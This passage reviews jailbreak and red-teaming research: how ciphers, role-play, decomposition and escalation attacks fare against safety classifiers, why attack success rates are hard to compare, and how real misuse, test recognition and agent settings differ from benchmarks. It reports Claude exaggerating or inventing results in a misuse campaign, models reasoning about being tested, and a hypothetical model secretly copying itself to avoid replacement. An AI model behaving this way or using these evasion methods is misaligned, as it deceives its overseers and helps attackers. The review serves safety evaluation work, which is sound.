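An attack can preserve the model's ability and still fail to get past the safeguards. Zhu and colleagues measured accuracy on harmless questions and assumed that the loss would be similar on harmful ones. They then ran the attacks with 25 harmful biology prompts to see how often Anthropic's classifier blocked them. It blocked nearly all exchanges for most attacks. Some complex ciphers evaded it 52 to 92 percent of the time, but they reduced the model's accuracy by roughly a third.

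The exception was an automated attack that adds optimised text but leaves the question in plain words. It evaded the classifier 92 to 100 percent of the time and lost less than 5 percent of accuracy. It isn't technical obfuscation as defined here, because it doesn't hide the request, but it shows that an attack can evade the classifier without a large loss of accuracy. Zhu and colleagues recommend that developers' safety cases, the arguments that a system is safe enough to release, should not rely on such a loss. Their evidence comes from a single company's models.

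### Decoding a request before checking it

One defence, called input normalisation, is to turn disguised text back into ordinary text before a filter reads it. *Baszta* (2026), a safety classifier for Polish, replaces look-alike letters and repairs odd spacing and repeated characters. Normalisation cut the share of its predictions altered by six kinds of character change from 8.7 percent to 3.0 percent, and eliminated the effect of look-alike letters.

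*DecipherGuard* (Yang, Fu et al., 2025) combines normalisation with further training of Llama Guard. The system detects and reverses two encodings and translates other languages into English. The table shows the percentage of harmful prompts each system blocked.

| Disguise | Llama Guard | DecipherGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Base64, a standard text encoding | 2.55 | 98.74 |
| Simple shift cipher | 4.84 | 84.91 |
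| Zulu | 32.73 | 76.33 |

The decoder accounts for only part of the improvement. Across ten kinds of attack, some of which involved no encoding, Llama Guard alone blocked 57.65 percent of prompts. Adding the decoder raised this to 76.23 percent, while further training on examples of the attacks, without the decoder, raised it to 92.31 percent. Using both raised it to 94.05 percent, so the decoder added less than two percentage points to the further-trained guard. However, the training examples covered the same ten kinds of attack as the test, so training may help much less against an unfamiliar encoding.

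The reported scores imply that DecipherGuard wrongly flagged about 1 percent of harmless prompts. Those prompts were general-purpose instructions, so the test doesn't show how the system handles a harmless message in Zulu or a programmer's encoded file. Decoding added about 38 milliseconds to a check that otherwise took 333 milliseconds.

A decoder can reverse only the encodings its developers anticipated, and an attacker can layer several encodings. *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision* (2026), which describes a scanner for AI payment agents, did not test layered encodings. The paper explains that, to catch them, the scanner would have to keep decoding and rescanning the text until it stopped changing.

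Zhang and colleagues also cite a proof by Fairoze and colleagues that no filter much faster than the model it protects can separate all harmful prompts from harmless ones. An attacker can always set a puzzle that the model has time to solve but the filter doesn't. This limit matters in practice because developers want filters to be small and fast.

### Checking the answer as well

An output check reads the model's response, so if the response is in plain language, the check doesn't need to decode the request. In *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters*, Xin, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested filters on both requests and responses with 417 harmful prompts, and found that nearly every attack could be detected by at least one filter.

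In their tests of an attack that presents requests as programming tasks, detection depended heavily on the filter. On Llama 3.1 8B, OpenAI's moderation tool flagged 5 percent of the disguised requests and 24 percent of the responses, and 76 percent of cases passed both checks. Llama Guard flagged 56 percent of requests and 61 percent of responses, and 20 percent of cases passed both. Meta's Prompt Guard, which checks for signs of an attack, flagged every request.

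An attack can pass both checks and still fail. The judge found harmful content in only 38 percent of the model's responses, so at least half of the cases that passed OpenAI's tool produced no harmful answer. Xin and colleagues conclude that filters still need a better balance between catching attacks and letting harmless requests through.

An attacker can try to avoid the output check by asking for the answer in code as well, but that may bring back some of the jailbreak tax. Guo and colleagues, cited by Zhu and colleagues, found that models struggled to reason when they had to write their reasoning in a cipher, even one they could translate accurately.

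## Can the success rates of the families be compared?

Published success rates don't support a general ranking of the four families. An attack success rate (ASR) depends on the target model, the list of requests, the number of attempts and the judge, and studies of different families rarely share all of these. The student challenge in Rome comes closest to a direct comparison, because everyone attacked the same model.

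### Seven families against one model

Giarrusso and colleagues divided their 48 students into groups and gave each group tasks from one of three areas. Some groups tried to elicit gender bias, ethnic bias or a breach of privacy. Others tried to get information that could cause harm, or to make the model hallucinate (state something false as fact). The rest attacked the system prompt by trying to get past an arbitrary restriction, learn the secret word or extract part of the prompt. Every group attacked Minerva-7B, mostly in Italian, and conversations averaged about three messages.

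Of the 1,364 conversations, 185 (13.6 percent) succeeded. The table gives the rates for the seven families and two extra categories: attacks that relied on trigger strings from earlier automated research, and conversations that used no technique. A conversation with several labels appears in several rows. The last column gives 95 percent confidence intervals calculated from the counts.

| Category | Conversations | Successes | Success rate | 95% interval |
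|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic attacks (trigger strings) | 51 | 12 | 23.5% | 14.0–36.8% |
| Data poisoning, including gradual escalation | 198 | 34 | 17.2% | 12.6–23.0% |
| Impersonation and fictional scenarios | 696 | 105 | 15.1% | 12.6–17.9% |
| Persuasion | 250 | 36 | 14.4% | 10.6–19.3% |
| Cognitive overload | 289 | 38 | 13.1% | 9.7–17.5% |
| Goal conflict | 624 | 74 | 11.9% | 9.6–14.6% |
| Privilege escalation | 100 | 11 | 11.0% | 6.3–18.6% |
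| Encoding and obfuscation | 139 | 13 | 9.4% | 5.5–15.3% |
| No technique | 110 | 7 | 6.4% | 3.1–12.6% |

The intervals for all seven families overlap. A standard significance test comparing the families with the highest and lowest success rates gives a p-value of about 0.04, but there are 21 possible pairs of families, and chance alone would produce about one result that low. The real uncertainty is also larger than the intervals indicate, because the same 48 people produced all the conversations, and some conversations may share their opening messages, since Giarrusso and colleagues describe them as branches.

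The difference between using a technique and using none is somewhat more convincing. Attacks with a technique or a trigger string succeeded in 178 of 1,254 conversations (14.2 percent), compared with 6.4 percent for plain requests.

### Why these rates don't isolate a technique

The students chose their own techniques, so each family's success rate also depends on the tasks for which they chose it. On the arbitrary-restriction task, 48 percent of attacks succeeded, far above the overall rate. Suppose two families each succeed 48 percent of the time on that task and 8 percent of the time elsewhere. If that task makes up 20 percent of the first family's conversations and 5 percent of the second's, their reported rates will be 16 and 10 percent. The choice of tasks alone would then produce a gap nearly as large as the one between the highest and lowest families in the table.

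The success rates of combined attacks are also hard to interpret, because students have no reason to add a second technique when the first succeeds but may try several when they keep failing. Combinations can therefore look weak because they are common in conversations that were already going badly. Gradual escalation used alone succeeded in 12 of 36 conversations (33 percent), about twice the rate for the whole data poisoning family. This may mean that escalation works better on its own, or that students who succeeded with it stopped there.

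Success rates also vary more between techniques within a family than between families. Telling the model how to begin its reply, a goal conflict technique, succeeded 31.1 percent of the time as part of combined attacks, compared with 11.9 percent for goal conflict as a whole. The "Do Anything Now" prompts succeeded in 7 of 22 conversations, about twice the rate for impersonation as a whole, but students tried them on only four of the nine tasks.

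The success rate for obfuscation depends on whether it includes short trigger phrases, which Giarrusso and colleagues classify as obfuscation. Students who used only these phrases succeeded in 12 of 41 conversations. If the obfuscation row includes those conversations, only 1 of its other 98 succeeded. If they are instead counted under automatic attacks, which also have 12 successes, the obfuscation row is a fairer measure of encodings and rewording.

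Role-play and technical obfuscation are also the only working families that match a single row. To isolate each family's effect, a researcher would have to assign techniques at random and test them on the same tasks with the same number of attempts.

### How repeated attempts raise a rate

If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is:

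P(success within k attempts) = 1 − (1 − p)^k

The term (1 − p)^k is the chance that every attempt fails. If each attempt has a 5 percent chance of success, ten attempts all fail about 60 percent of the time, so the attacker succeeds at least once about 40 percent of the time.

| Chance of success per attempt | 1 attempt | 5 attempts | 10 attempts | 50 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 5% | 10% | 39% |
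| 5% | 5% | 23% | 40% | 92% |
| 20% | 20% | 67% | 89% | over 99.9% |

A study that allows 50 attempts can report almost the same attack success rate for an attack that works on 1 percent of attempts as a study that allows ten attempts reports for an attack that works on 5 percent.

Chouldechova and colleagues found a published comparison with a much larger imbalance. On Llama 2 13B, one method had an ASR of 89 percent with 392 responses per request, and the other had 31 percent with one response per request. Even a request with a 1 percent chance of success per attempt would succeed at least once in 392 attempts about 98 percent of the time. Chouldechova and colleagues liken the mismatch to judging a new drug by two-year survival and the old one by three-year survival.

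They also tested repetition alone by sending 160 plain requests to Llama 2 7B and collecting 50 responses to each at a highly random setting. They got at least one apparent success for 83 percent of the requests. In an earlier study, the best of 17 jailbreak methods reached 88 percent on this model with a similar number of attempts, and many of the others stayed below 60 percent. The two studies used different judges, so the figures are only roughly comparable. Still, researchers should credit an elaborate attack's technique only if it succeeds more often than plain requests given the same number of attempts.

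The formula also has to be applied to each request separately, because an average doesn't show how the chance of success varies between requests. Suppose the average chance of success on one attempt is 20 percent. If every request has that chance, nearly all will succeed at least once in 49 attempts. If half the requests have a 40 percent chance and the rest have none, at most half can succeed. Chouldechova and colleagues saw this effect when they varied the randomness of a model's output. The average success rate for one attempt stayed near 20 percent at most settings, but the rate over 49 attempts rose with randomness because fewer requests had almost no chance of success.

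Real attackers can try again, so it is reasonable to report a success rate over many attempts. That rate measures whether a persistent attacker eventually succeeds, while a single-attempt rate measures how often one message works.

### Two conditions for a fair comparison

Chouldechova and colleagues treat an ASR as an estimate of an underlying probability. To define that probability, a study needs a threat model that specifies which responses count as successes, the population of requests from which the test list is drawn, and the conditions of the attack, such as the attacker's access and resources. Two ASRs are comparable if they meet two conditions. The first is conceptual coherence, which requires the underlying probabilities to be of the same kind. Two ASRs fail this condition if one covers a single attempt and the other covers 392 attempts. The second is measurement validity, which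 requires each ASR to estimate its own probability accurately.

ASR has little validity as a measure of safety if the supposedly harmful requests aren't harmful. In the earlier study of 17 methods, models complied with 31 to 52 percent of the plain requests, and with 80 to 94 percent in some categories. Some of the requests asked for dating-app tips or an explanation of how subscription websites work. Chouldechova and colleagues checked the ten requests about political activities against OpenAI's policy. Answering was clearly against the policy for one request, borderline for seven and clearly allowed for two.

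The studies also start from very different baselines. Before any role-play, the average ASR was 40 percent in Qin and colleagues' experiment, but no model exceeded 4.5 percent in Lu and colleagues'. An ASR of 65 percent would be a moderate increase in the first study and a very large one in the second.

### How judge errors change the result

A judge can miss harmful responses and can flag harmless ones. Let α be the true success rate, t the share of harmful responses that the judge flags, and f the share of harmless responses that it flags by mistake. The ASR that a study should expect to report is:

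expected ASR = t × α + f × (1 − α)

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two models each comply with exactly half of the requests and the judge is 80 percent accurate on both, but the reported ASRs are 46 and 60 percent. This happens if the judge flags 76 percent of the first model's harmful responses and 16 percent of its harmless ones, but 90 and 30 percent of the second model's. A judge's overall accuracy therefore can't show that a comparison is fair.

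The same bias can affect comparisons between families, because each family changes what the response looks like. A threat in a villain's voice, a badly decoded cipher and an answer spread over six turns are likely to cause different kinds of error. If researchers know both error rates, they can correct the ASR by rearranging the formula:

α = (ASR − f) ÷ (t − f)

To find those rates, they need human labels for each family and each model.

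*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), a large audit, suggests that the errors can be severe. It ran five attacks on four open models with up to 32 billion parameters, using 100 requests from HarmBench. People then labelled 6,642 responses that an automated judge had flagged as harmful. They agreed with the judge on only 1,437, or 22 percent, even though they counted partial compliance and instructions that wouldn't work as harmful.

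The researchers then tested four other judges on 2,746 of these responses, half of them harmful, so guessing would be right 50 percent of the time. The judges' average accuracy was below 60 percent. Accuracy also varied with the target model. On responses to plain requests, one judge was right 45 percent of the time for Llama 3.1 8B and 58 percent of the time for Gemma 27B. On some requests the judges were almost unanimous and consistently wrong, which weakens the case for solving the problem by requiring several judges to agree.

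False alarms inflate the ASR much more when an attack makes repeated attempts. Suppose a model refuses every time but the judge wrongly flags 5 percent of its refusals. If the errors are independent, ten attempts per request will produce an ASR of about 40 percent. *A Coin Flip for Safety* found this kind of inflation in an attack that tries up to 10,000 random variations of a request. In one comparison, that attack had the highest reported ASR, but the lowest after the researchers allowed for false alarms.

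The audit covers only responses that one judge had already flagged, so it leaves out most of the obvious refusals. Judges would probably do much better on a complete set of responses. The audit also can't show how many harmful responses the first judge missed, so its correction can lower an ASR but never raise it. None of the five attacks corresponds neatly to one of the four families, so the size of the error for each family is unknown.

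### What counts as a success?

Some disagreements between judges are about the definition of harm. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 76 red-teaming papers and found that only five developed their own definition of harm, while 23 gave none. Most of the others took a definition from earlier work or left it to the judge.

The researchers then gave eight automated judges the same responses from Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B. For one attack, a human annotator counted success rates of 4.2 percent on Llama 2 and 5.0 percent on Llama 3. The automated judges' figures ranged from 1.9 to 7.7 percent, and two of them disagreed about which model was weaker:

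- The HarmBench classifier put the rates at 4.4 percent for Llama 2 and 1.9 percent for Llama 3. It missed 16 of Llama 3's 26 successes, mostly fake news and fake reviews. The difference between the models was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.
- OpenAI's moderation tool put them at 3.5 and 7.7 percent, a significant difference. It reads the response without the request, and it flagged 32 refusals by Llama 3, mostly because they mentioned bombs or weapons.

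The ASR also depends on the scoring threshold. When one judge rated harm from 1 to 5, counting a score of 3 or more as a success gave an ASR of 4.6 percent, while counting only a 5 gave 1.3 percent.

Part of the disagreement arises because success can mean either that the model did what the request asked or that its answer could plausibly hurt someone. The human annotator combined the two, counting any steps towards a weapon, even unworkable ones, but counting fake news only if it could do some harm. Wan and colleagues relied on a single annotator, and someone else could reasonably draw the line elsewhere, so they treat the human labels as a reference point and not as the truth.

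Large differences were much more stable. For every model, all eight judges rated a second attack, which changes the model's internal activity, as more successful than the first. The gap ranged from 58 to 91 percentage points, depending on the judge and the model.

### How instructions shape what red-teamers find

A red team's results also depend on what the organisers ask for. In psychology, the framing effect is the tendency of people's decisions to change with the wording of a problem. Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, looked for a similar effect in red-teaming. They reviewed 228 earlier exercises and methods and found that the instructions differed along thirteen dimensions, from length to whether they defined harm.

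They then took real instructions from five organisations, including Anthropic, Meta and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. A language model rewrote each set for three kinds of harm and three levels of detail, which produced 45 versions. The same AI attacker followed each version to attack five open models, and the attack method and the judge also stayed the same. Feffer and colleagues analysed 20,812 responses.

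| Feature of the instructions | ASR |
|---|---|
| Worked examples | 21.7% with, 14.4% without |
| Definition of harm | 15.1% with, 18.7% without |
| Length | 18.0% short, 14.9% medium, 19.2% long |
| Detail about the target harm | 18.3% low, 16.1% medium, 17.3% high |

Changing the kind of harm named in the instructions typically shifted the odds of success by a factor of about 1.24, nearly as much as changing the target model did (about 1.31).

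The effects of examples and definitions are less certain than they appear in the table. Each came with particular source instructions, of which there were only five, so some other feature of those instructions may explain the effects. Also, the red-teamers were AI agents, and people may respond differently. However, Feffer and colleagues found the same main patterns when they repeated the work with an unnamed leading proprietary model as attacker and as target.

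Instructions to participants can bias comparisons between families by favouring one technique. If organisers supply a worked example of role-play but none of a cipher, participants will probably write better role-play prompts. A higher success rate for role-play might then reflect the example more than the technique.

### Why discrimination matters more than a high rate

A developer usually wants to know whether a model is safe enough to release, and an attack with a high success rate isn't necessarily the best way to find out. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, argues that the important measure is discrimination, the difference between how often a procedure succeeds on unsafe models and how often it succeeds on safe ones.

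Let q₁ be the chance that the procedure elicits harm from an unsafe model, and q₀ the chance that it does so from an acceptably safe one. If the procedure fails to elicit harm, which is called a null result, the evidence in favour of safety is:

evidence in bits = log₂[(1 − q₀) ÷ (1 − q₁)]

Each bit of evidence for safety doubles the odds that the model is safe. Suppose that a procedure succeeds on 90 percent of unsafe models and 10 percent of safe ones. It fails on 10 percent of unsafe models and 90 percent of safe ones, so a failure is nine times as likely if the model is safe. A failure therefore provides log₂ 9, or 3.17, bits of evidence. Someone who began with even odds should put the probability of safety at 90 percent after one failure.

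If the procedure succeeds on 90 percent of both safe and unsafe models, it also fails equally often on both. The ratio is then 1 and a null result provides no evidence, although the ASR on unsafe models is still 90 percent. If the procedure succeeds on 90 percent of unsafe models and 85 percent of safe ones, five separate null results provide only 2.92 bits of evidence in total, less than one null result from the first procedure. Kaur chose these rates to illustrate the calculation, and they don't describe any real attack.

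An entire adaptive attack campaign counts as one trial, even if the red-teamer sends 100 messages, each based on the last reply. A second trial requires starting again with a different person or random seed. Counting the messages as 100 trials would greatly exaggerate the amount of evidence.

Fixed lists have a similar problem, because many frameworks apply several tactics to the same request, and the results for related prompts tend to agree. The usual correction is:

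effective sample size = n ÷ [1 + (m − 1) × ρ]

Here n is the number of prompts, m is the number in each related group, and ρ is the correlation within a group. With ten versions of each request and a correlation of 0.1, a list of 1,000 prompts provides about as much information as 526 independent ones.

A large fixed list can be good evidence about common failures. If a model produces harmful output for 1 percent of prompts, a test needs 299 independent prompts to keep the chance of seeing no failures below 5 percent. At a rate of 0.1 percent, it needs 2,995. With 520 prompts, the size of one widely used list, a model with that lower rate would show no failures 59 percent of the time.

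These calculations give a different reason to prefer one family over another. A cipher that gets past every model can't help to tell them apart, so a moral argument that works on only some models may be more useful. To estimate q₁, researchers need a reference model they already know to be unsafe, and Kaur notes that developers almost never report an attack's success rate on one. Researchers also need q₀, the rate on an acceptably safe model. None of the comparisons between families above gives both rates.

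However, an attack that doesn't distinguish between models can still be useful, because a red team that wants to find and repair a weakness learns something from any genuine success.

### Which rankings hold up?

A difference in success rate between attacks is most credible when it is large and the attacks were tested with the same requests, target models, attempt limits and judge. Few comparisons between families meet that standard, and in those that come close, the ranking of the families varies by target model.

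In the 2023 tests by Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, the best role-play prompt beat a common text encoding on GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 but never worked on Claude v1.3, although other attacks did. TRIAL, the method based on ethical dilemmas, beat all its rivals on only half of the models. Obfuscation came last in Rome, possibly because the small target model was poor at decoding. Moral licensing in the strict sense cannot be ranked because it has no measured attack success rate.

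Some narrower comparisons are better supported. Within role-play, villain roles weaken refusal more than moral-hero roles do, and a large gap remained when Qin and colleagues swapped the two sets of tasks. Gradual escalation probably works better than repeating the same request, but the margin is uncertain.

### Where the leading models stand

Some recent test results for leading models measure ability, not resistance to jailbreaks. AISI spent five months building a simulated company network and expected no model released in 2026 to break into it. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts, with a median time of about 15 hours and a median cost of $168. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. AISI tested the OpenAI models without the cyberattack guardrails that the public versions have,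 so the result shows what those guardrails need to block but not how well they block it.

Most of the figures for the four families come from small open models. Leading models can be much harder to jailbreak, and they differ considerably from one another. Only two of the four leading models in FAR.AI's tests resisted every attack, and the multi-turn attacks run by Wei, Lee and Erichson succeeded more than three times as often on Gemini 3.8 Flash as on GPT-5.6 Luna. The unnamed proprietary model in Feffer and colleagues' study had a lower ASR than the open models, but it also produced stronger attacks when it played the attacker.

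None of these studies measured how long an expert needs to get past the safeguards of a leading model, which would be more informative than a percentage. If attempts were independent, half of all attackers would succeed within 14 attempts at an ASR of 5 percent per attempt, and within 693 at 0.1 percent. But experts learn from each failure, so they could need far less effort. The 30-minute limit in Scale AI's 2024 study of a small open model is a poor guide to how long an attack would take on commercial systems that add separate filters and monitor accounts.

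Kumari reports in *Explained* that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, has released the first version of a common framework for rating the severity of jailbreaks. The framework covers attempts to bypass cybersecurity safeguards, so it doesn't provide a common scale for other kinds of harm.

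## Do these methods make safety tests more like real use?

These methods make safety tests more like some of the misuse that developers have reported, because real attackers also invent cover stories and split up their work. But that resemblance doesn't guarantee that a method's success rate in tests predicts failures after a model's release, and no published study appears to show that it does for any of the four methods.

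### What ecological validity means

In the 1940s and 1950s, the psychologist Egon Brunswik argued that experimenters should sample situations as well as people. In a 1944 study, he had a student stop at irregular moments of ordinary life and estimate the size of whatever was in view. Brunswik called this representative design. He used "ecological validity" to mean how reliably a cue indicates a fact about the surroundings, such as how well an object's position in the visual field indicates its distance. Later psychologists used the term more loosely for the resemblance between an experiment and everyday life, and most discussions of AI tests use it that way too.

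A red-teaming framework with a representative design would draw its prompts from those that real attackers send, in the same proportions. None of the frameworks described so far does this.

A realistic test can still lack construct validity, which is the degree to which a test measures what its designers claim it measures. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026), in *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, give the example of a questionnaire on extraversion, whose scores should match how outgoing people are in daily life. Chouldechova and colleagues found permitted requests on a list of "harmful" prompts. Such a request might come word for word from a real conversation, but a model that answers it has done nothing wrong.

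A test can also be severe without being realistic. The philosopher Deborah Mayo calls a test severe if it would probably have exposed a fault that was there. Engineers may load a bridge far beyond its normal traffic for this reason. Similarly, testing a model with a strange cipher that no criminal would use may still reveal a weakness, but it wouldn't show how often that weakness will cause harm.

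### Datasets that announce the harm

The best argument for changing the wording of test prompts is that the lists testers usually start with contain phrases that someone planning a crime has good reason to leave out. In *Intent Laundering*, Golchin and Wetter (2026) examined AdvBench and HarmBench, two lists of harmful requests that many later benchmarks reuse. Both rely heavily on phrases that openly declare a bad purpose, such as "without getting caught".

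In Brunswik's original sense, ecological validity is how well a cue predicts the thing it is used to judge. In the datasets, alarming phrases almost always accompany a harmful aim, so they predict harm very well. They predict it less well in ordinary use, where a novelist may write the same words innocently and a careful thief may avoid them. A model that relies on these phrases to recognise harm will therefore do better on the test than in use.

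The lists are also repetitive. Golchin and Wetter found that more than 45 percent of AdvBench's 520 requests were nearly identical to another request on the list. When they kept one request from each group of close duplicates, 207 remained, so a good score on the full list is weaker evidence than it seems.

To test how much refusals depended on overt wording, they had GPT-5.1 rewrite the requests without the alarming phrases while keeping the harmful aim. They tested ten models, including Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Llama 3.3 70B. They also added a third list, StrongREJECT, which they had not used in the design, and for that list they replaced Sonnet 3.7 with Claude Sonnet 4. A rewritten request counted as successful only if the response was unsafe and usable in practice. The table gives the average attack success rate (ASR) across the ten models.

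| Dataset | Requests tested | ASR, original wording | ASR, cues removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 207 | 3.9% | 87.5% |
| HarmBench | 200 | 10.6% | 79.1% |
| StrongREJECT | 288 | 3.5% | 88.1% |

Every model's ASR on the rewritten requests was at least 70 percent on every list. An effect this large and consistent is strong evidence that low ASRs on the original lists overstate how safe these models were. It also fits Xue and colleagues' account of refusal triggers.

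It is less certain how much of the increase comes from removing the cues. The rewriting also moved some requests into fictional settings, which can weaken refusal by themselves. A version that changed only the wording would separate the two effects. GPT-5.1 also both rewrote the requests and judged the responses. Golchin and Wetter compared its judgments with people's, but automated judges have often flagged harmless responses in other studies. They may be especially unreliable when deciding whether advice about a fictional world would work in the real one.

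Golchin and Wetter make the broader claim that real attackers avoid overt language. This is plausible, and they cite older work on deception and computer security to support it, but they did not compare their rewritten requests with a sample of real attacks. Their experiment shows that the standard lists are too easy. To show that the rewritten requests are realistic, researchers would need records of what attackers write.

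### How people misuse models

Such records come mainly from two places. People post jailbreaks online, and developers publish threat reports about accounts they have banned.

Role-play appears often in both online jailbreaks and threat reports, though in different forms. Many of the online jailbreaks that Shen and colleagues collected use stock personas or fictional worlds. The operators in threat reports more often lie about who they are. Google's Threat Intelligence Group reported in November 2025 that some hackers had posed as players in a security competition and others as students.

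Anthropic published a more detailed case that month in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*. The company attributed the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which used Anthropic's programming agent, Claude Code, against about 30 organisations and broke into a few of them. The operators told Claude that they worked for a legitimate security firm and were doing defensive testing. They also split the attack into small technical tasks that looked harmless on their own. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the work, although some of the results Claude reported were exaggerated or invented.

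This campaign combined a false identity, a moral justification (that defensive testing serves a good end) and decomposition. It is the clearest evidence that techniques from several of the families occur together in serious misuse. But Anthropic's account can't show how much each part contributed, or whether any would have worked alone.

Incrementalisation appears in other threat reports. In October 2025, OpenAI described Russian-speaking criminals who wanted malicious software. When the company's models refused their direct requests, the criminals asked for separate pieces of code that had innocent uses. Collections of jailbreaks are a poor place to look for this technique because they mostly contain single prompts.

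Moral justification is usually part of a false identity, as it was in the espionage campaign. None of these accounts describes an operator who built a record of good conduct and then relied on it, so they contain no examples of moral licensing in the strict sense.

Technical obfuscation is rare in the threat reports but common among experts who test safeguards. Most of the jailbreaks that Zhu and colleagues tested came from experienced red-teamers attacking deployed safeguards, and most used ciphers. The subject of the requests may explain the difference. A request for help with a biological weapon has few innocent explanations, and strict filters screen for it, so a red-teamer may need to hide the words. Security professionals ask for network scans every day, so a hacker can ask for one openly and lie about the reason.

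Publicly posted jailbreaks and developers' threat reports are a biased sample of real misuse. People who post jailbreaks often do it for fun, as Inie and colleagues found in their interviews, and their prompts may differ from those of criminals. Threat reports cover only the cases that a developer detected and chose to publish. An attacker who used a good cipher, or spread a task over accounts that nobody could link, might never appear in one. Much of the misuse in these reports needs no jailbreak, because it involves requests for translations, debugging or persuasive text that a model would provide to anyone.

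### Attackers in the laboratory

A red-teamer in a study usually wants a judge to mark a response as harmful, but judges often accept instructions that would fail in practice, and a criminal wants instructions that work. A criminal also risks losing an account or going to prison, and may have to get past monitoring that a study leaves out. Laboratory results could therefore overstate the danger. They could also understate it, because a state-backed group can spend weeks on one target, whereas the students in Rome had two hours.

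Benchmark prompts also differ from real queries. Kaur compared AdvBench and HarmBench with 9,089 real queries from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of conversations with chatbots. On two measures, the average similarity among the benchmark prompts was 0.18 and 0.19, but the similarity between those prompts and the real queries was about 0.06.

That comparison shows that the benchmarks don't represent ordinary use, but their designers never intended them to. They could still closely resemble real attacks. Testing this would require a large public collection of real attacks, and Kaur knows of none. The paper argues that building one should take priority over enlarging the existing benchmarks.

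Without such a collection, even a perfect score is weak evidence of how the model behaves in use. Let Q be the distribution of prompts in the test, P the distribution in real use, and A the set of prompts on which the model fails. Q(A), the chance that a test prompt falls in A, can be close to 0 while P(A) is close to 1. Adding more prompts from Q doesn't rule this out. Researchers need some reason to believe that P and Q are related. This problem is separate from the statistical limits of a clean result.

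Safety tests that use stock personas, for example, can become less like real use. Once developers have trained a model to refuse a well-known persona, a test that still uses it mainly measures whether the model recognises an old prompt.

### When a model recognises the test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is probably being tested. If this recognition changes the model's behaviour, its test results may not predict how it behaves in ordinary use.

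In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI measured how often models recognise that they are being tested. They collected GPT-5.2's responses from real ChatGPT conversations, several kinds of test, and a simulated deployment in which the model gave new answers to real users' earlier messages. A separate copy of GPT-5.2 read each conversation and decided whether it came from a test. Other monitors searched the model's written reasoning for explicit statements that it was in an alignment test, and for any reasoning about how people oversee it, which the researchers call metagaming.

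| Source of the conversations | Classified as a test | Mentions an alignment test | Metagaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real use | 5.4% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Simulated deployment | 5.1% | 0.007% | 0.08% |
| Tests of scheming (covertly pursuing other goals) | 99.99% | 26.8% | 61.9% |
| Tests of reward hacking (cheating to get a high score) | 100% | 1.2% | 76.0% |

The model could nearly always identify a test when asked, but it mentioned alignment tests in its own reasoning much less often. The ability to recognise a test is therefore a poor measure of how often a model thinks about being tested. Written reasoning can also miss cases, since a model may react to a cue without mentioning it.

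The detector relied mostly on obvious features of format, such as exam-style questions. This suggests that a long list of one-line harmful requests could also be easy to recognise as a test. But Williams and colleagues did not include jailbreak tests, so we can't tell from their figures how often prompts from any of the four families would be recognised. A plausible cover story might make a prompt look more natural, while a famous persona or a cipher might make it look more artificial.

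A model may refuse a jailbreak because it recognises an attack or because it recognises a test. If it refuses a well-known persona prompt because it recognises an attack, it should also refuse a criminal who sends the same prompt. The refusal is misleading only if the model would have complied with the criminal, which could happen if it refused because it thought an evaluator was watching. A test can also make a model look less safe than it is, because a model that believes the situation is artificial may see no harm in answering.

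Williams and colleagues found that reasoning about tests and oversight appeared to affect the model's decisions more often in alignment tests than in simulated deployment. This supports the concern, although a monitor that reads written reasoning can't establish what caused a decision. A better experiment would compare refusal rates for the same jailbreak in two settings that differ only in how much they resemble a test.

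### From answers to actions

Some safety tests describe a situation and ask the model what it would do. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young argue that the answers are poor evidence about AI agents, which are models connected to tools and memory by software called a scaffold. To infer an agent's behaviour from a model's answers, a tester has to assume that the scaffold won't change the behaviour much.

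They give four reasons to doubt that assumption:

- a test supplies a short description with the important facts picked out, while an agent may have to find those facts among emails, messages and files
- a test often offers a few fixed answers, while an agent can build a complex action from many simple ones
- a test usually ends after one answer, while an agent adjusts to the results of what it has done
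- a scaffold can prompt the model to plan, and it can store information from earlier sessions

For example, a test might tell a model that its company will replace it tomorrow and ask whether it would secretly copy itself. An agent in the same position might instead see a cheerful email about an upgrade, among others about lunch plans and a fire safety policy, and have to work out what the upgrade meant for it.

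Some evidence suggests that chat tests can miss harmful behaviour that appears when models act as agents. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young cite work by Andriushchenko and colleagues in which models that usually refused harmful requests in chat often carried them out as agents, even without a jailbreak. MacDiarmid and colleagues found that standard training on human preferences corrected a misaligned model's behaviour in chat tests but not in agent tasks. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young describe the evidence as preliminary and treat the question as open.

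Their criticism applies strongly to MoralLedger, which has a fictional character, fixed options and almost every other feature they object to. It applies less to jailbreak tests, because the model receives the attack itself instead of a description of one. When the danger lies in the text of an answer, as with instructions for a weapon, researchers can observe the harmful behaviour directly in a chat test.

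The chat test leaves out much of what matters for agents. In the espionage campaign, Claude's actions caused the harm, and the operators' cover story had to stay believable through a long series of them. Unlike a chatbot with no tools, an agent can also find evidence that contradicts a cover story, such as a file showing that the target never agreed to a security test. Testing the four families on agents would be more realistic, but a result for one scaffold might not hold for another, and customers can build their own.

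### When users change and nobody attacks

The inputs to a deployed model also shift naturally, without an attacker. *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (Seegmiller and Preum, 2026) studied these shifts in WildChat. WildChat is a public dataset of about a million conversations from people who agreed to share them in return for free access to OpenAI's models between April 2023 and May 2024.

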